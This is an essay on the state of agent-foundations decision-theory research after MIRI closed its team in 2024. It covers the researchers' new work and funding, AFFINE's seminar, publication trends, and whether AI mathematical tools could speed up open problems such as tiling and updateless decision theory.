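Reflective oracles are MIRI's own work. Fallenstein and Taylor worked there, and MIRI supported the research. Wyeth and colleagues, including Taylor, built directly on that research in their paper. AIXI and the grain of truth problem arose independently of MIRI. Meulemans and colleagues started from these, but they also used reflective oracles and took the idea of embedded agency from Demski and Garrabrant.

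Infra-Bayesianism builds on the practice of judging choices by the worst case over a set of probabilities, which statisticians and engineers were using long before 2020. Kosoy and Appel added a consistent way to update such sets and applied it to problems involving predictors. Kosoy has said that the result basically solves Newcomb's problem, the counterfactual mugging and similar puzzles that MIRI wrote about. The transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem shows that this claim needs qualification, but nobody now makes as strong a claim for UDT.

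None of these papers offers a standard of fairness, and the convergence theorems do not specify which equilibrium the players should reach when several are possible. The theorems also do not cover agents that rewrite themselves or build successors. Logical updatelessness remains an open problem too. An agent with a reflective oracle can look up any digit of pi immediately, so it never has to decide whether to act as if it had not yet calculated the digit.

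## Where did the researchers go, and did the closure slow the work?

Of the people who left MIRI in 2024, only Demski has clearly continued to publish on decision theory. Garrabrant and Eisenstat have turned to causality and concepts, and there is little public information about who employs them. The closure set Demski's research back by months and left the field without a dedicated team. But Garrabrant had stopped posting about decision theory more than a year earlier, so the closure cannot explain the whole decline in decision-theory work.

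### What each person does now

MIRI named only Garrabrant when it announced the departures. Demski confirmed that he had lost his job too. Eisenstat had worked on the same problems as both of them since at least 2017, though his position at MIRI in 2024 is unclear. The table also covers three close associates: Appel, Kosoy and Soto.

| | Role at MIRI | Employer or funder since June 2024 | Main subject now |
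|---|---|---|---|
| **Abram Demski** | Agent foundations researcher | AFFINE; grants and donations for 2025 and 2026 | When one agent can trust another |
| **Scott Garrabrant** | Research fellow | Not found | Causality and abstraction, in a paper from December 2024 |
| **Sam Eisenstat** | Not found | Not found | Condensation, a theory of concepts |
| **Alex Appel** | Associate; exact role not found | Not found | Not found |
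| **Vanessa Kosoy** | Associate; exact role not found | Not found | Infra-Bayesianism and learning theory |
| **Martín Soto** | Worked with Demski; exact role not found | Not found | Not found |

MATS lists Demski as a research scientist at AFFINE, a small organisation that grew out of an attempt to find the team a new home. His main work there is on trust. In a second, more speculative project, he tries to guess what advice engineers could draw from a finished theory, and to turn those guesses into experiments on systems like today's language models.

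Garrabrant has said much less in public. He still calls himself a MIRI research fellow on *User:Scott Garrabrant*, his page on a website about number sequences. His one known paper since the closure is *Factored space models* (2024), written with Eisenstat and four others. It builds on a theory he published in 2021 and deals with cause and effect between descriptions at different levels of detail, such as the pixels of an image and the objects in it. The paper came out less than six months after he left, so he probably did much of the work at MIRI.

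Eisenstat's new subject, condensation, is a mathematical theory of how to divide a description of the world into concepts. Its main result, the objectivity theorem, gives conditions under which two people who divide the same data well must arrive at nearly the same concepts. *research directions in condensation*, a research plan from 2026, illustrates this with biased dice. Someone sees a long list of numbers, each the sum of rolls of two different dice, and knows which numbers share a die. Each die contributes to many of the numbers, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same set of numbers. Anyone who looks for a few hidden quantities that account for the list should then find each die's bias.

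The match is looser in other cases. Suppose two people describe a random walk, a path that goes up or down by one at each step. One records its height halfway along, then at the quarter points, and so on, while the other divides the path at different places. Their quantities won't correspond one to one, but any one of the first person's can usually be worked out with fair confidence from a few of the second person's.

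In a September 2026 talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) presented the theory as a possible explanation of why different neural networks learn concepts that partly match one another's and people's. *Natural abstractions*, a page in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, places Eisenstat's work in a field of research on similar questions, which it estimates has one to ten full-time researchers.

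Demski has taken up condensation as well, though it is not decision theory. He wrote a detailed review of it, *Condensation*, in November 2025. He now places most of his hope in it because he wants definitions of agency and alignment that would survive a change in an AI's basic concepts. The earlier research on paperclip-and-staple bargains and repeated coin tosses assumed that everyone already shared a set of concepts.

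### Money and a new home

Demski had been out of work for a little over a month when he published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024. Several people, some at MIRI, had told him to continue roughly the same research. He had no grant yet, so he asked readers for monthly donations through Patreon. He hoped this would spare him from having to justify his work in regular grant applications.

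Readers gave Demski advice and sometimes money. One calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level of support he offered to earn a salary. Others urged him to ask for larger sums, and someone soon signed up to pay $500 a month, which helped but was far from enough to live on. When he advertised in the autumn for people to join his project on tiling, he was still looking for funding and was not going to be paid for running it.

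In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski reports that during 2025 he obtained grants and donations to cover that year and 2026. He does not name the donors. In January 2026 he began raising money for 2027 on Manifund, a website where people can fund individual projects. His position is therefore much better than it was in 2024, though he has to raise money for each year of work.

Supporters of the team had meanwhile tried to find it a shared home. In 2024, one organiser thought the most likely short-term solution was an organisation that would host the researchers as individuals. Another supporter thought this was the right way to start, and that it would be a good sign if the researchers later converged on a common direction, but that nobody should push them into one.

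The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker that supports work on humanity's long-term survival, on behalf of several people who had left MIRI. An organiser reported that AFFINE received only relatively small amounts and that the researchers still seemed likely to apply for money separately. Duleba, MIRI's former communications manager, turned to independent alignment research in 2026 and was also waiting for a decision from the fund.

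Independence, which some supporters had welcomed, was of limited use to the group without someone to lead it. A MIRI employee later said that, in the institute's history, projects had a chance of succeeding only when someone with a clear and ambitious vision took charge of them. Nobody appears to have done that for the whole team.

AFFINE held its first seminar only in 2026. About thirty people attended, at a chateau in Bohemia, in the Czech Republic. The nineteen listed mentors included Demski and Kosoy. The organisers wanted people to think about the whole alignment problem instead of picking a piece they could finish in a month. Most participants had a scientific background, but some worked or hoped to work in governance or public communication.

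The organisers struggled to persuade people that nobody would judge them on what they produced. Halfway through, they stopped the programme and told everyone that far too much effort was going into presentable results. They also built an app where participants could offer to teach one another, partly because the field has so few good mentors.

A month later, participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10 and their willingness to recommend it at 9.1. The scores show that they enjoyed the seminar and found it useful, but don't measure whether it produced any new researchers in decision theory, which was only one of its subjects. AFFINE plans another seminar as early as the end of 2026 and wants to add a fellowship for longer work.

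Researchers in the field also meet at ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment. Demski wrote *Understanding Trust* for the 2024 conference and *Communication & Trust* for the 2025 one. Two of the four people he mentored in spring 2025 became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*, which is the clearest case of anyone new joining the team's old research since it left MIRI.

### What did the closure itself change?

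A rough count of works by Garrabrant, Eisenstat, Appel and Soto shows who stopped publishing on decision theory and bargaining, and when. It includes only works that propose or prove something new about how agents should choose, bargain or trust their successors. A series of posts counts as one work.

Between January 2022 and June 2024 they produced at least four such works:

- Appel's bargaining posts, which led to the ROSE value
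- Garrabrant's posts on geometric rationality
- Soto's argument that updatelessness does not end commitment races
- Appel's UDT1.01 series

No comparable work by any of the four from July 2024 to September 2026 has come to light. Demski published five comparable pieces in that period: *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, *Understanding Trust*, *Communication & Trust*, *Geometric UDT* and *Coherent Care*. Kosoy has also continued to publish on infra-Bayesianism, but her work is not counted here because she works mainly on learning theory.

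The total has therefore not collapsed, but it now comes almost entirely from one person. That makes the research fragile and leaves fewer people able to find its mistakes. Work on bargaining theory has declined more steeply. Of Demski's five works, only *Geometric UDT* uses a bargaining rule as its main tool, and the parties in it are hypotheses inside a single agent.

Garrabrant's posts and papers had slowed before he left MIRI, so it is hard to attribute the slowdown simply to the closure. *Scott Garrabrant*, a list of his forum posts, shows a burst of writing on geometric rationality in November and December 2022 and a question about utility in April 2023. A copy of the list from April 2025 shows nothing newer, so he had posted nothing there for fourteen months when he left. The latest papers in MaRDI portal's *Scott M. Garrabrant*, an entry in a mathematics database, are from 2021 and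 concern the structure of agents and the order of events in time.

The closure's effect on Demski is easier to see. He spent much of his research time in the first half of 2024 on the discussions that led to the decision, and afterwards he had to look for jobs and apply for grants. He still had no funding that autumn. He kept working, and published *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* during this period, but he probably lost the equivalent of several months.

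A more lasting loss is that the researchers no longer work in one place. One researcher in the field argues that progress often comes from small groups that build up very specific knowledge over many years. Outsiders can't see much of this knowledge, because a group may have solved three parts of a problem and be stuck on the fourth. If that is true of agent foundations, then separating the team destroyed knowledge that no list of publications would show. There is some evidence for this in *Seeking Collaborators*, where Demski wrote that many results and ideas about tiling were unpublished, and that none of his summer's work with Soto on updateless decision theory had yet come out. Anyone who wanted to continue that research would first have to ask one of them about it.

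MIRI's own secrecy may have done as much damage. For years it kept research private unless there was a reason to publish, because it feared helping companies build dangerous AI faster. Demski said in his 2024 appeal that this had left him somewhat burned out. People at MIRI had always had the idea that something would happen if they found a good enough result, but he never knew what. He also thought that secrecy significantly slowed research by depriving it of feedback, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. He still wanted to keep some work secret, mainly dangerous work on making AI more capable.

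After leaving, Demski tried to work in the open. He recorded most of his project's meetings, but he disliked editing the recordings and had put only two online by January 2026. In November 2025 he published a post every day at Inkhaven, a writing residency, which let him write up many ideas he had wanted to publish for some time, though more roughly than usual. *Geometric UDT* came out that month. Leaving seems to have removed one obstacle to his research and created another, though it is hard to say how much of what he published MIRI would have allowed, since the team had published freely on decision theory while he was there.

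Other explanations for the slower pace are also plausible. MIRI had been reducing its research since 2020, but ROSE and geometric rationality both appeared in 2022, so a smaller programme did not prevent new ideas. The difficulty of the problems explains more of the slowdown. Garrabrant in 2017 and Appel in 2024 were both unable to make an updateless theory work with logical induction. Still, only a handful of researchers have ever worked on these questions, so their slow progress is weak evidence that a larger group would fail.

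The rise of language models does not seem to have directly drawn the former team away from theoretical work. Demski's experiments with the models are a secondary interest, and Garrabrant and Eisenstat's newer work is as theoretical as their earlier work. The models' rise may have done more to discourage newcomers. Demski suspects that few people work on tiling partly because they expect powerful AI soon and the results are still far from practical. MIRI's leaders gave the same reason for parting with the team, so the research would probably have struggled to attract people even if MIRI had kept the team.

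### Could AI make up for lost time?

MIRI had judged that the team's work would take too long. In an open letter drafted in 2024, a supporter argued that AI might soon help with the work. That argument is stronger now because AI systems have become much better at mathematics.

Some of the evidence comes from four professional mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes computer programs to search for solutions, then keeps and varies the better programs. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that they gave it a new problem every day or two for a few months and made progress on dozens.

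The group First Proof has tried to test AI on the steps that mathematicians need in ordinary research. For the first round, members took ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from their own unreleased papers and gave everyone a week to prove them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of the proofs from OpenAI's model appeared to be correct. A Google DeepMind system seemed to get six, though experts disagreed about one. A second set followed in June 2026. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten basically right.

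AI has also solved problems that nobody had solved before. In results from May 2026, a system settled 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By August OpenAI had published ten proofs for other problems. It said there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade, and that it had spent under $2,000 on each. Willison (2026), a blogger who follows AI, pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. Without that number, nobody can tell how likely the system would be to solve a decision theorist's problem.

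Some of the team's unfinished problems look suitable for help from AI. Appel could not prove that a ROSE agreement always exists when people can't pay each other, and an AI could search for a proof or a counterexample. Demski and his co-authors conjectured that a few more rules for logical inductors would give a tiling theorem for UDT1.0. Demski has said that Anthropic's Claude 4.8 was "over some sort of tipping point" for him, in that he could now keep making progress with it.

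Other problems have not yet been turned into statements that anyone could prove. Nobody knows how an agent should choose which of its calculations to ignore, or how to divide a prior into the hypotheses that bargain in *Geometric UDT*. Demski told a prospective collaborator that several of his smaller goals were ordinary mathematics, but that new tiling theorems would need new ideas and philosophical skill. AFFINE's organisers expect AI to keep improving fastest where a computer can check the answer. They think the shortage will be of people who can find the right questions.

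A simple calculation shows how much this matters to MIRI's argument. The median forecast in MIRI's 2023 poll was that powerful AI would arrive in nine years. If the remaining work would take people thirty years, and half of it is proving theorems that machines could do instantly, the other half would still take fifteen. Proofs would have to make up at least 70% of the work for the rest to fit into nine years. The same machines may also speed up AI development, which would leave less than nine.

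So AI help weakens the case for treating the whole programme as too slow, though it does not refute MIRI's pessimism. It also makes experienced researchers more valuable, because the usefulness of a checked proof depends on its assumptions. Even if a computer confirmed every line of the proofs in *Understanding Trust*, someone would still have to notice that one of them comes close to assuming its conclusion.
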